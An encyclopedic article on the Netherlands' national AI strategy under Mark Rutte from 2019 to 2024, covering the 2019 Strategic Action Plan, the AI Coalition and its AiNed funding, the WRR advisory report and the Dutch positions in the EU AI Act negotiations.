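# Dutch national AI strategy under Mark Rutte, 2019 to 2024

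## The 2019 Strategic Action Plan and the cabinets behind it

The Dutch national AI strategy is a set of plans, programmes and negotiating positions that the government developed between 2019 and 2024 under Prime Minister Mark Rutte. It began with the *Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence* (SAPAI) of October 2019. Alongside the plan, the government set up the AI Coalition, a partnership with companies, universities and civil society groups, and backed it with public money. The government also took part in negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. In January 2024 it published a vision on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or computer code.

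### Rutte's cabinets and the ministers responsible for AI

Rutte, who led the centre-right liberal party VVD, headed four consecutive cabinets between October 2010 and July 2024. The last two made nearly all of the AI policy. The third Rutte cabinet took office on 26 October 2017, resigned on 15 January 2021, and stayed on as a caretaker for almost a year. A caretaker cabinet governs until its successor takes office and by convention leaves contested new policy to that successor. The fourth Rutte cabinet took office on 10 January 2022, resigned on 7 July 2023 after a dispute over asylum, and governed as a caretaker until 2 July 2024. Caretaker cabinets therefore governed for about two of the four and three-quarter years between SAPAI and Rutte's departure.

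No minister had AI as a portfolio. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy took the lead, and its state secretary (a junior minister), Mona Keijzer, presented SAPAI. Stef Blok and Micky Adriaansens later headed the ministry. The Ministry of the Interior was responsible for AI in government and for "public values", the Dutch policy term for interests such as privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and transparency. Kajsa Ollongren ran that ministry in 2019, and from 2022 its state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, had digitalisation in her title. Sander Dekker, Minister for Legal Protection in the third cabinet, dealt with algorithms in the justice system.

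A Dutch prime minister chairs the cabinet but has no formal power to give ministers orders, and the main AI papers came from the ministries. SAPAI has no foreword by Rutte, and he was not among the six ministers and state secretaries who signed the Dutch cabinet's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), a reply to a major advisory report on AI. The coalition agreements are closer to his own decisions, since he took part in them as party leader. The agreements of his first three cabinets did not mention AI, according to *Comparison of AI Strategies in Finland, Sweden and The Netherlands* (Lazo, Bodea and colleagues, 2023), a study by the applied research organisation TNO. These documents do not show what Rutte said about AI in speeches, at press conferences or among other European leaders.

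### The childcare benefits scandal

The third cabinet resigned in January 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal that still affects Dutch debates about algorithms in government. The tax administration pays working parents a contribution to their childcare costs. Over more than a decade, its officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small errors in their paperwork, and demanded the full benefit back. To help select cases, a computer model gave applications a risk score, and staff examined those that scored highest. The score depended partly on whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, a use of nationality that the Dutch Data Protection Authority judged unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020. Officials, not the model, reclaimed the money, under rules that courts long read as all or nothing. A parliamentary committee called the outcome an "unprecedented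 injustice" in December 2020.

### Where the plan came from

The push for a national AI plan began outside the ministries. In the autumn of 2018 a small informal group published *AI voor Nederland* ("AI for the Netherlands"), a report it had put together within weeks. According to Lazo and colleagues, its members were the employers' federation VNO-NCW, the research funder NWO, TNO, a network of joint university and company AI labs, and a public-private team for the ICT sector. The group argued that Dutch AI research was strong but too weakly linked to business, especially to innovative smaller firms, and that fixing this would require a national public-private partnership.

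The Ministry of Economic Affairs took up the idea and formed an AI task force, with members from IBM, Philips, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, VNO-NCW and TNO. Another reason for a national plan was the European Commission's coordinated plan for AI, published in December 2018, which called on member states to write their own. Keijzer presented the Dutch plan on 8 October 2019. Two letters to parliament accompanied it, one from Ollongren on AI, public values and human rights, and one from Dekker on legal safeguards for data analysis by the government.

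The government argued for urgency mostly on economic grounds. It warned that other countries were investing heavily and that AI markets can tip towards "winner takes all", which could leave the Netherlands dependent on others and harm its economic security, autonomy and well-being. It considered the country well placed, with good networks, a digitally skilled population and strong research. But the Dutch share of the world's AI publications had dropped from 4% to under 2%, most AI work at large companies was still being planned or piloted, and smaller firms were further behind.

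Nearly all the footnotes under the passage on urgency lead back to *AI voor Nederland*, and the figure that 86% of companies expected AI to have a major impact on their sector came from EY and Microsoft. The government therefore took much of its sense of urgency from organisations that stood to gain from a national programme, though this does not make the argument wrong.

### Three tracks and eleven objectives

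SAPAI's main objective is to capitalise on the opportunities of AI while safeguarding the public interests involved. The plan divides this aim into three tracks with eleven objectives.

| Track | Objectives |
|---|---|
| 1. Capitalising on societal and economic opportunities | AI solutions for societal challenges; optimal use of AI in public tasks; more AI entrepreneurship |
| 2. Creating the right conditions | Leading research and innovation; training and talent; more usable data; high-quality digital connectivity, including computing power |
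| 3. Strengthening the foundations | Protection of public values and human rights; AI that everyone can trust; open markets and consumer protection; security |

Under track 1, the police had founded the National Police Lab AI with university researchers to study how AI could make policing more effective and what ethical problems it raised. The Ministry of Defence promised a vision on military AI for 2020. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs would appoint six liaison officers for start-ups in places from San Francisco to Singapore.

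Track 2 contained a broad research agenda from NWO, a new national supercomputer and a reform of the school curriculum. The government planned to add digital literacy to primary and secondary education and write it into law in 2021, one of the few actions with a date that can be checked. In January 2023, Adriaansens said in a committee debate in the Dutch House of Representatives that digital literacy was not yet in the curriculum and that the cabinet was looking at whether it should be (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023).

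Every Dutch university that offered a bachelor's programme in AI had capped enrolment for 2019–2020 because it could not find enough lecturers or the money to pay them. The government called this undesirable and asked the universities to address it in their sectoral plans.

Track 3 consisted largely of research and supervision. Tilburg University would study the privacy risks of facial recognition. The labour inspectorate would run an algorithm over all job advertisements from 2018 to detect age discrimination. The government would investigate whether regulators were equipped to supervise algorithms, and several public bodies were working out when government algorithms should be public. This last effort led to a first public register of government algorithms, which was online by January 2023, though Van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer that registration could not become compulsory before 2024.

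### Risks in the plan, and risks left out

Most of SAPAI's discussion of risk concerns rights. It covers discrimination from biased data, breaches of privacy, pressure on free speech from automated filtering, the effect of AI on human dignity and choice, and court cases in which nobody can see which algorithm shaped a decision. The plan requires AI with a large impact on people to be "controllable". The government meant something closer to "auditable", the term on the plan's overview chart, though "controllable" now suggests keeping a powerful system in check. It wanted people to know when AI played a part in a decision, who is responsible for errors and how to challenge the result.

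The chapter on security covers malware that looks for weaknesses on its own and alters itself to avoid detection, hostile parties that seize control of autonomous vehicles or vital infrastructure, and text, sound and images that are almost impossible to tell from the real thing. It appeared three years before ChatGPT made such text commonplace. The government also pointed to a consensus at the United Nations that future autonomous weapon systems should remain under "meaningful human control".

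In almost all of these cases the danger comes from a person with bad intentions or from poor data and design. The plan does not discuss AI with general, human-level abilities or systems that escape their developers' control. It comes closest in the chapter on competition, where the government wrote that "entirely autonomous algorithmic cartels" might develop, meaning pricing software that colludes without any agreement between people. The government did not connect this possibility to any research on more capable systems. It did write that looking ahead was important, and the longest horizon among the studies it listed was five to ten years, for a legal project at Utrecht University.

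SAPAI also omits the tax administration's risk scoring, and mentions that body only in connection with the tax treatment of training budgets. Elsewhere the government listed "risk models" among the benefits of AI for supervisory authorities, as a way to deploy inspectors more selectively, and under track 1 it described initiatives to identify potential poverty early. Both ideas may be sound, but they closely resemble what went wrong with childcare benefits. The general safeguards in track 3 would have applied to them, and Dekker's accompanying letter dealt with government data analysis as a separate subject, so the plan left out a specific example more than it left out the relevant principles.

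### The annual update

The Dutch government described SAPAI as an agenda "that is updated annually". Parliament would hear about progress through the yearly report on the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, a broader policy from 2018, and each ministry would evaluate its own actions.

The plan had still not been updated when Lazo and colleagues published their comparison in September 2023, almost four years later. Broader documents had taken its place, chiefly a strategy for the digital economy from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and a working agenda on "value-driven digitalisation" from the Ministry of the Interior, both from 2022. This finding does not show how well the ministries reported on individual actions in the meantime. Some of the people whom Lazo and colleagues interviewed said that SAPAI was only ever a snapshot, though the name "strategic action plan" suggests otherwise.

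### "Opgave AI" and the cabinet's reply

One of the studies in track 3 grew into the most thorough official advice on AI of the period. It came from the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government on long-term questions. SAPAI lists the study among its actions, but the request for it came before the plan. In *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, the letter that presented the finished report to parliament, Blok (2021) dated the request to 11 June 2018. (Lazo and colleagues give the year as 2019, which must be a slip.) Thirteen ministers and state secretaries from nine ministries requested the advice, according to *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI*, an article in the Dutch medical trade publication Oncologie.nu.

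The report, *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie*, appeared in November 2021. The WRR regards AI as a "system technology", one that changes society as a whole and so cannot be left to a single policy field. It set the government five tasks:

- **Demystification:** learn what AI can and cannot do, and help the public to do the same, starting with algorithm registers.
- **Contextualisation:** choose where the Netherlands wants to excel in AI, and train the people who work with it.
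- **Engagement:** strengthen civil society, and make sure that developers hear from the people whom AI affects.
- **Regulation:** draw up a broad agenda for legislation that also deals with surveillance and the concentration of power.
- **Positioning:** conduct "AI diplomacy" abroad and prepare for information warfare.

The last of the eleven recommendations was to build a policy infrastructure for AI, beginning with a coordination centre that has a direct link to the cabinet.

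By then the third Rutte cabinet had been a caretaker for ten months. Blok left the reply to the next cabinet, citing the report's length and the complexity of the tasks. He thought it might come before the summer of 2022, but it came on 7 October. *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*, an annex to the letter with the six signatures, goes through the WRR's tasks and recommendations in turn. The cabinet welcomed the report but declined to set up the coordination centre.

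### The debate of January 2023

Parliament's committee for digital affairs discussed the reply on 25 January 2023, with four members present. That same day, Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, Rutte's party, had published a newspaper article written entirely by ChatGPT, which had been released two months earlier.

The sharpest criticism in the Tweede Kamer record came from Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV, a right-wing opposition party. She called the reply an evasive manoeuvre and "window dressing", and listed the answers she had found in it: it is on the agenda, we are working on it, that is up to Brussels. She had expected an implementation plan with dates. When the chair pressed her, she conceded that the new algorithm register and a new algorithm supervisor at the Data Protection Authority counted as action. She also objected that the cabinet had presented its budget for people who struggle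 with computers as an answer to the WRR's call for public understanding of AI. Adriaansens replied that people can only use AI once they know how a computer works.

The minister still saw no need for a separate coordination centre. She said SAPAI had laid the basis for a joint approach, and that a committee of senior civil servants on digitalisation, the AI Coalition with its roughly 500 participants, and the new supervisor had since strengthened it. Van Weerdenburg answered that this was a patchwork, and that meetings between officials were no substitute for one independent place where anyone could go with a question. Adriaansens acknowledged that the WRR had worked on its report while the ministries were making their own plans, and that the two might not have been connected well enough. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the governing party D66 asked whether the cabinet saw the need for an up-to-date,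 overarching AI strategy, three years after SAPAI.

Rajkowski, speaking also for the Party for the Animals, briefly raised the subject that SAPAI had left out. She suggested "value alignment" as a direction for policy, which she explained as making sure that advanced AI keeps acting on values people consider important. Researchers had worked on the problem under that name for years. Adriaansens thanked her for "this innovative suggestion" and promised to raise it in the European negotiations. Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks, the green party, recalled that the House had passed a motion after the benefits scandal to rule out risk models based on ethnicity, and asked what had become of it.

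Two months later, *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (2023) raised the coordination centre again, putting the WRR's argument for it before the full House.

### A comparison with Finland and Sweden

The TNO study is the fullest assessment of SAPAI. Research institutes in Finland and Sweden produced matching reports on their own countries. Lazo and colleagues interviewed nine people directly involved in the Dutch strategy or the AI Coalition, then checked the results with them in a workshop. The study is not fully independent, because TNO had belonged to both the group behind *AI voor Nederland* and the task force, and SAPAI assigns it several actions. If anything, this makes the criticism more credible, because the interviewees had little reason to belittle their own work.

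They regarded SAPAI as a milestone that had helped ministries coordinate, but most could not say what it had achieved. Some saw it more as a stocktaking of existing projects than a new agenda, and said it lacked indicators for measuring success. Most found the government too "hands-off" and the process slow. More than three years passed between the 2018 report and the first projects funded by the main investment programme. They named talent as a particular weakness, since a plan to train more AI specialists achieves little while universities are turning students away.

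Finland had started a national AI programme earlier, in 2017, with the aim of becoming a frontrunner. Its government steered the programme centrally, which made it faster but gave small firms and civil society less say. Sweden published a short, non-binding statement in 2018 and relied heavily on private money for research. The Dutch took time to build consensus, a habit they call *polderen*. Although Finland moved faster, its programmes lacked the mandate and resources to carry out their own recommendations, and their direct impact also seems to have been limited. All three strategies were high-level papers without a concrete roadmap.

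Lazo and colleagues declined to call any of these choices good or bad because the effects of such a strategy are diffuse and slow to appear. International rankings are not much help in judging them either. The Netherlands rose quickly in an index of how ready governments are to use AI, catching up with Finland and Sweden within three years, but a major reason was that countries earn points in the index for having an AI strategy.

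## The AI Coalition and its public funding

The government left much of SAPAI's first track to the AI Coalition, a partnership it had helped set up, which started on the day Keijzer presented the plan. The government reasoned that companies would ultimately determine whether the country led or followed in AI, because they respond to market demand. The state would create good conditions and use AI in its own work. This choice gave an employers' federation, several large companies and hundreds of other organisations a say in the national strategy, and later a chance to share in a programme worth about €200 million.

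### Founders and members

The AI task force that had contributed to SAPAI also designed the coalition, between February and October 2019. The task force's members also included the company Seedlink, a public-private team for the ICT sector called Dutch Digital Delta, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Cees Oudshoorn, a director of VNO-NCW, chaired it. He and Focco Vijselaar, a director-general at the ministry, signed the foreword to the founding agenda of the coalition, called the Nederlandse AI Coalitie in Dutch.

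Besides signing, ministry officials used their network to bring in founding partners, and later noticed that start-ups were missing and helped recruit them, according to *Evaluatie PPS’en Kennis & Innovatie* (Hendricksen, Hissink Muller and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation by the consultancy Birch for the ministry. ECP, an existing organisation, applied for the ministry's grant and ran the secretariat, so the founders could begin without first creating a legal entity.

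The coalition had 65 participants in October 2019 and 350 by July 2020. In April 2021 TU Eindhoven, a member, put the number at more than 400, while the government's announcement that month gave "more than 250", probably an older count. By 2024 there were 584, which made it the largest AI coalition in Europe. Most of the growth came in the early years, and Hendricksen and colleagues attribute it partly to the coalition's application for a large government investment. Some organisations joined because they were interested in the money.

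### How the coalition works

The founders organised the work as a grid. The columns are application areas, such as healthcare, energy, agriculture and food, security and manufacturing. The rows are five "building blocks" that every area needs: skilled people, research and innovation, data sharing, public acceptance and inclusion, and support for start-ups and growing companies. Working groups on the building blocks were meant to solve common problems once, so that a hospital and a factory would not each have to work out how to share data safely.

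Participants choose the projects in each application area, and the coalition's central desk brings them together and helps them find funding. The coalition eventually had eighteen working groups, and it reached smaller firms through seven existing regional networks that became "AI hubs".

Companies in the Nederlandse AI Coalitie with a turnover above €25 million were to pay €15,000 a year and most others €1,000, and all were to contribute several working days a month. Start-ups, schools and charities could offer work instead of the fee. The coalition budgeted about €1.2 million a year for the desk, expecting half of it from the ministry. Hendricksen and colleagues found that the ministry's €600,000 in practice covered almost 80% of the first budget, and that participants contributed about 20% throughout. The ministry's share later fell to just under 30%, mainly because other ministries and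 AiNed, the coalition's investment programme, were also paying.

The founding agenda also set eight goals for the first three years. Some were concrete, such as ten tested AI applications and 400 extra researchers at Dutch institutions. Others were more aspirational, such as recognition at home and abroad as the engine of the Dutch approach to AI.

### What the government gained and risked

For a modest sum, the government gained a network it could hardly have built alone. Hendricksen and colleagues broadly support the confidence Adriaansens expressed in the coalition in January 2023. They found great progress on all eight goals, active regional hubs and trust between members, and noted that several ministries had come to use the coalition as a policy partner. Their evidence is limited, however, because they relied on documents and interviews with people involved, and judged the country's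 standing in AI by four international rankings that the coalition had picked itself.

One risk was a conflict of interest. The coalition listed lobbying for additional AI funding among its activities, and promised that the "considerable" investment it was preparing would benefit its participants. Several of the organisations behind *AI voor Nederland* could therefore apply for money from a programme they had helped to design. This is common in Dutch innovation policy, and the companies knew where the obstacles were. But the government had little independent advice on whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

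The funding arrangement included some safeguards. An independent committee assessed the investment proposal, and government agencies, not the coalition, were to distribute most of the money through grant schemes. In 2022 the state funded the management of AiNed. *Besluit tot verlening subsidie* (du Chatenier and Netten, 2022), the grant decision issued on behalf of the government's enterprise agency, required the foundation that ran the programme to avoid conflicts of interest, give no company preferential access to results, and make those results available to everyone free of charge.

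The other risk was a loss of direction. The ministry advised the coalition but could not steer it strongly, which is consistent with complaints from TNO's interviewees about a "hands-off" government and from Van Weerdenburg about a patchwork. The Birch evaluation describes several problems inside the coalition. Prospective members often set conditions for joining, which the coalition refused. Some participants only wanted to get something out of it, and others left because the money took too long. The secretariat became too small for the coalition's membership, and working groups without a paid coordinator were less effective. Start-ups took part in activities but had little role in setting the agenda.

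Participants surveyed in 2023 did not always see the value of membership. The coalition responded with a new strategy and, in 2025, moved its activities to a separate foundation, AIC4NL.

### The spending of 2019 and 2020

SAPAI came with hardly any new money for AI. An appendix listed what ministries were already spending, and the Government of the Netherlands estimated its basic funding for AI research and innovation at about €45 million a year, in five parts:

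- €15 million to help companies take part in European technology programmes
- €11 million from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, for TNO, regional development agencies and an allowance for public-private research
- €10 million for security research by TNO for the Ministry of Defence
- €5 million from other ministries, including Justice and Security, the Interior and Agriculture
- €4 million from the Ministry of Education and the research funder NWO, for research with companies.

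The estimate left out AI projects funded under general schemes such as the research tax credit, because the government did not earmark that money by subject. It also left out €18 million for the new national supercomputer and a €19 million grant to six universities for research on how AI can strengthen human intelligence.

NL Times' *Artificial intelligence the focus of Cabinet's new digital strategy* gave a different figure in July 2020, reporting that the cabinet had invested €64 million in the coalition in 2019 and would double that amount in 2020. The coalition cannot have received that much, since its desk cost about €1.2 million a year. The €64 million was more likely the government's total spending on AI, because it equals the €45 million plus the €19 million university grant. The English version of SAPAI also suggests a larger total. It puts the government's funding at "€45 million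 a year, including €45 million for AI research and innovation", and the first figure was probably meant to be higher. If this reading is right, the €64 million for 2019 combined yearly spending with a single grant.

That month the cabinet also announced €23.5 million for the coalition to research and develop AI. This too was far more than the coalition's running costs, so most of it must have been for research projects. The cabinet hoped public and private investment together would reach €2 billion in seven years.

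### The AiNed award

The coalition's main hope for public funding was the National Growth Fund. The third Rutte cabinet set up the fund to raise long-term economic growth through one-off public investments, and planned to spend €20 billion over five years. Ministries submitted proposals, an independent committee assessed them, and the cabinet made the final decision based on the committee's advice. Keijzer submitted the AiNed programme, named after the group behind *AI voor Nederland*, in the first round in September 2020.

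The committee was convinced of the need. It thought AI could raise productivity considerably. It also thought that SAPAI and the coalition had laid a foundation but that obstacles remained: organisations shared too little data, companies and public bodies had too few innovative applications, specialists were scarce, the public knew little about AI, and the legal and social rules were unclear.

On 9 April 2021 the Council of Ministers, by then a caretaker cabinet, adopted the committee's advice. The Government of the Netherlands' *Innovative projects given additional €1.35 billion boost* announced €276 million for AiNed, but only €44 million was a firm award. Another €44 million depended on the programme meeting certain conditions. The remaining €188 million was a reserve, for which the coalition needed a more detailed plan and a new assessment.

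The second decision came on 14 April 2022, under the fourth cabinet. Du Chatenier and Netten record that €116.5 million of the reserve was awarded, bringing the total to €204.5 million. The figures add up only if that total includes both amounts of €44 million.

| Part of the AiNed budget | Announced in April 2021 | Total after April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm award | €44 million | €44 million |
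| Conditional award | €44 million | €44 million |
| Reserve | €188 million | €116.5 million |
| Total | €276 million | €204.5 million |

AiNed therefore lost €71.5 million of what the cabinet had announced a year earlier, all of it from the reserve. The Netherlands AI Coalition also puts the award at €204.5 million. The figure appeared again in January 2024, when the government presented its vision on generative AI, but it referred to the 2022 award, not new money for generative AI.

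The budget has since shrunk further. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds, the fund's advisory committee, puts the award at €189 million in its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, as do Hendricksen and colleagues. The reason for the €15.5 million difference is unclear.

### What AiNed pays for

AiNed runs from 2021 to 2030. Its first phase had four parts: labs, fellowships for AI researchers, participation in European research networks, and participation in European innovation programmes. The labs, called ELSA labs after the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI, study how to use AI responsibly in a particular field. They are the part of AiNed closest to SAPAI's third track, on public values.

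Later parts are more commercial. Companies work with research institutions in innovation labs to bring AI products to market faster, and with educational institutions in learning communities to train employees. Computable, a Dutch ICT trade publication, reported that AiNed had selected four innovation labs and five learning communities, in healthcare, mobility and logistics, manufacturing, and energy. About €70 million had gone to earlier projects. AiNed also supports start-ups, and more than 100 smaller firms are developing AI products through a separate scheme.

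Progress has been slow. At the end of 2025, halfway through the programme, the ministry had committed €93.6 million, about half of the award. It did not formally grant the money for the innovation labs, the learning communities and four ELSA labs until the first quarter of 2026. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds nevertheless considers AiNed on schedule with its preparatory milestones and its partners' financial commitments. Participants had pledged €76.9 million, and other subsidies added €178.1 million. The partners included 161 smaller firms, 39 educational and research institutions and 15 large companies, so the money has reached organisations beyond the multinationals that helped to found the coalition.

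AiNed was to train 10,000 employees, but it and the ministry agreed to replace this target with tailored training for each company. The committee expects the change to make training more effective, which may be true, but it will also make success harder to check. AiNed's long-term aim is for the Netherlands to hold or improve its place in an international index of AI readiness, though the committee acknowledges that such rankings do not correspond directly to what the programme measures.

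The National Growth Fund is meant to increase economic growth, but no published figure yet shows how much AiNed has contributed. Hendricksen and colleagues excluded AiNed from their evaluation because it falls under the fund's evaluation. Under the 2022 grant decision, AiNed was due for a midterm evaluation in mid-2025. A review of the whole fund began in March 2026, and its final report was expected in autumn 2026, according to Dialogic's *Midterm evaluation National Growth Fund* (2026).

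### ROBUST and GPT-NL

ROBUST, a ten-year research programme on trustworthy AI, began under the fourth Rutte cabinet and has its own budget of about €87 million. Universities, companies and public organisations work together in the programme. NWO provides €25 million and the participants provide most of the rest, so the full amount should not be counted as government spending.

In 2023 the government made €13.5 million available for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. TNO is developing it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the universities' ICT cooperative, which also received the supercomputer money in SAPAI. The model is meant to reduce dependence on foreign models, a concern already raised in SAPAI.

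### The fund and the coalition after Rutte

In 2024, the parties that formed the next cabinet, including the VVD, agreed to scrap the remaining rounds of the National Growth Fund. The fund was originally planned at €20 billion, but *Aanvullende advisering Nationaal Groeifondsprojecten (inclusief reactie kabinet) zomer 2026* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2026) puts it at €11 billion for 50 projects. Existing projects keep their awards, and the last of them will finish by 2040. But the fund's committee can still advise against releasing conditional or reserved money, and in July 2026 the cabinet followed such advice and cancelled a €236 million reserve for plant-based plastics.

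The coalition has outlasted the cabinets that created it. The Ministry of Economic Affairs now funds AIC4NL directly, and the foundation coordinates AiNed. AIC4NL is also part of the consortium behind the AI factory in Groningen, which will cost about €200 million, roughly as much as the whole of AiNed. The project combines a supercomputer designed for AI with a centre of expertise for smaller firms, start-ups, researchers and public bodies.

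Officials also increasingly favour building an AI industry in the Netherlands. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds wants AiNed to focus more sharply on this goal, in line with the AI Delta Plan of November 2025 and the Wennink report on the Dutch economy. For 2026 to 2030, AiNed has to fit these newer ideas into projects the coalition first proposed in 2020.

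## The Dutch position in the negotiations on the EU AI Act

SAPAI left the protection of public values mostly to existing law, research and supervision. The first binding rules specifically for AI came from the European Union. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The member states' ministers in the Council first agreed on their own version, called the general approach. The European Parliament adopted a different one, and the two institutions then negotiated the final text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues.

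The Council decides on laws like the AI Act by qualified majority, so the Netherlands could not veto it alone. The ministries of Economic Affairs, Justice and Security, and the Interior shared responsibility for the Dutch position. Lisa Vermeer coordinated that position at Economic Affairs. According to her presentation *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Council discussed the proposal at 37 meetings and in seven written rounds before it reached agreement, and Dutch officials met every week in the spring of 2022 to settle their views.

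### The Act's risk categories

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans practices with an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition by the police in public spaces. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements before they enter the market. These systems include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes in eight areas, among them education, recruitment, public benefits, law enforcement and migration. The developer, or "provider", has to manage the risks, check the training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show in advance that the system complies. Chatbots and deepfakes carry a limited risk, and the main requirement is that people know they are dealing with AI. Other systems face no new requirements,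 though companies can adopt voluntary codes. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, which the Council and the Parliament added later.

### The first assessment, May 2021

The first Dutch assessment of the proposal was Sigrid Kaag's *Fiche* of 31 May 2021. Kaag was foreign minister in the third Rutte cabinet, which was by then a caretaker government. The cabinet welcomed the proposal and agreed that riskier systems should face stricter rules and that European rules were better than separate national ones. It also hoped that the EU could set a standard for the rest of the world.

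Most of the Dutch cabinet's objections concerned unclear wording. The Commission's definition of AI included decision trees and classical statistics, and the cabinet feared that it could cover every information system that uses an algorithm. The cabinet also could not tell exactly what the bans covered, when a public body that built a system for its own use would count as a provider, or how large a change to a system would require a new assessment. It asked for a "learning approach", with room to adjust the rules based on experience. It also opposed letting the Commission amend parts of the Act for an indefinite period, and wanted much more than the proposed three months to set up national supervision.

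The cabinet expected the Act to cost more than the Commission had estimated. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €10,000 per high-risk system, against average development costs of €170,000. The Dutch assessment describes this as an extra 4 to 5%, although the two figures give almost 6%. Organisations that use a high-risk system would pay another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These amounts excluded audits and the cost of any delay during assessment. The cabinet thought the burden could keep small firms out of the market, and that it would be relatively heavy for the government, because many high-risk areas are public tasks.

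The cabinet was also sceptical of the Commission's estimate that supervision would require between 1 and 25 full-time posts per country. It wanted existing regulators to supervise AI in their own fields, with a clear division of work, and the judiciary to supervise AI in the courts. It accepted that the proposal gave citizens no new rights, but wanted people to know how they could seek redress under other laws.

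By October 2021, after a series of workshops with the Commission, the cabinet had softened its objection to the definition. It told MPs that it understood the approach, because the risk to people mattered more than how advanced an algorithm was. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), which contains these answers, also shows that the cabinet did not know how many small firms the Act would affect. The cabinet planned to consult these firms before taking a firmer position on costs.

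### Facial recognition in public spaces

In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for much broader bans than the Commission had proposed. They wanted to prohibit companies as well as the police from using any automated system to recognise people in public spaces, whether by face, voice, fingerprints or gait. They also wanted to ban systems that use biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, and most systems meant to recognise emotions.

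The third cabinet replied on 18 October in its *Brief van de Ministers voor Rechtsbescherming en van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021). It shared the authorities' concerns but rejected absolute bans. It argued that the law usually allows the state to limit a fundamental right if a statute provides for the limit, the limit is necessary and proportionate, and no milder means would work. Absolute prohibitions, such as the one on torture, are exceptions. The cabinet therefore preferred bans on the principle of "no, unless". It found the proposed ban on emotion recognition too vague but was willing to look at a more targeted one. Emotion recognition systems do not always process biometric data, so EU privacy law's ban on processing such data does not always cover them, though the law's other requirements still apply.

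Three days earlier the cabinet had responded to a call for a ban on biometric identification in public spaces from the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch public body that studies technology and society. In *Reactie op Rathenau Instituut* (Blok, Grapperhaus and colleagues, 2021) the ministers called a general ban neither necessary nor desirable. They added that an exception in the AI Act would not by itself allow the Dutch police to use real-time facial recognition, which would still need a basis in other law. The Commission had confirmed this reading. This requirement is a safeguard, but it leaves the decision to later Dutch governments and parliaments, which a European ban would not have done.

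The fourth Rutte cabinet took over this position. In *Geannoteerde agenda formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, Micky Adriaansens (2022) wrote that the coalition agreement had guided the Dutch stance, which was to oppose police use of biometric identification without strict legal limits and oversight. The agreement is the closest link between the negotiations and Rutte himself.

In October 2023 the cabinet told MPs that the Council's exceptions for police use of facial recognition were too broad in three places, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023). It wanted to limit the exception for threats to life to imminent threats, and to delete the exception for threats to health. It also wanted to delete an exception for any crime that carries a sentence of at least five years under national law. Countries set their own sentences, and the cabinet gave the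 example of a member state that might one day criminalise a sexual orientation. Under the exception, the police there could use facial recognition to track people down for it.

The cabinet was less strict about software that predicts crime. D66 supported the European Parliament's proposal to ban such systems. The cabinet replied that risk assessments could be fair and very useful to public bodies if they had enough safeguards. It wanted all of them classed as high-risk, which would have been much stricter than the Council's text but short of a ban.

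### Why the cabinet accepted the general approach

Adriaansens told parliament on 23 November 2022 that the cabinet intended to accept the Council's text because it contained the "lion's share" of what the Netherlands had asked for. The cabinet now considered the definition of AI broad enough to cover the important uses without including everything. The high-risk list also included systems that decide whether people are entitled to benefits, which was the area of the childcare benefits scandal.

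She named four changes made at Dutch request:

- Public authorities must register their use of high-risk AI in an EU database.
- People and organisations can complain to a regulator if they suspect a breach of the Act.
- The risk analysis for a high-risk system must cover fundamental rights.
- Regulators and lawmakers can learn more from "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's guidance.

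The Netherlands had also argued successfully for national supervision by one or more regulators and for a clarification that countries could still make their own decisions about the use of AI. The evidence for Dutch influence is the minister's account, and other governments may have asked for the same things.

The Netherlands wanted public bodies to tell people whenever they used high-risk AI in a decision that affected them, but this important request failed. Adriaansens did not mention this in the November letter, and parliament read in October 2023 that the proposal "did not make it" into the Council's text. Parliament had also asked for a compulsory human rights assessment before an organisation uses an algorithm to judge people. The cabinet pointed to the risk analysis in the Act, but the provider carries out that analysis, often without knowing exactly how a customer will use the system.

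### Priorities for the trilogues

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and Spain negotiated for the member states in the second half of that year. On 6 October, Adriaansens sent the Dutch parliament the government's priorities, which were general-purpose AI, the bans, citizens' rights and supervision. She acknowledged that Dutch influence was limited at this stage because Spain worked from the Council's text, reopening that text could upset the balance between member states, and negotiators would trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

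The cabinet took a position between the two texts on citizens' rights. It welcomed the Parliament's plan to make both companies and public bodies tell people about high-risk AI. But it opposed a right to go to court over how a regulator had handled a complaint, mainly because this might burden regulators. It also thought that the Parliament's human rights assessment for organisations using high-risk AI would duplicate the provider's work, and that these organisations could not judge risks in a system's design or training. The Netherlands submitted a compromise under which they would assess only "residual risks", those that arise from their particular use and that the provider could not have foreseen.

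The cabinet generally preferred the Council's text on the bans. It thought some of the Parliament's proposals would cause problems for law enforcement, migration, tax and social security, although Dutch risk models had done serious damage in the last two areas. It wanted several national regulators, plus European supervision of AI systems with a systemic impact.

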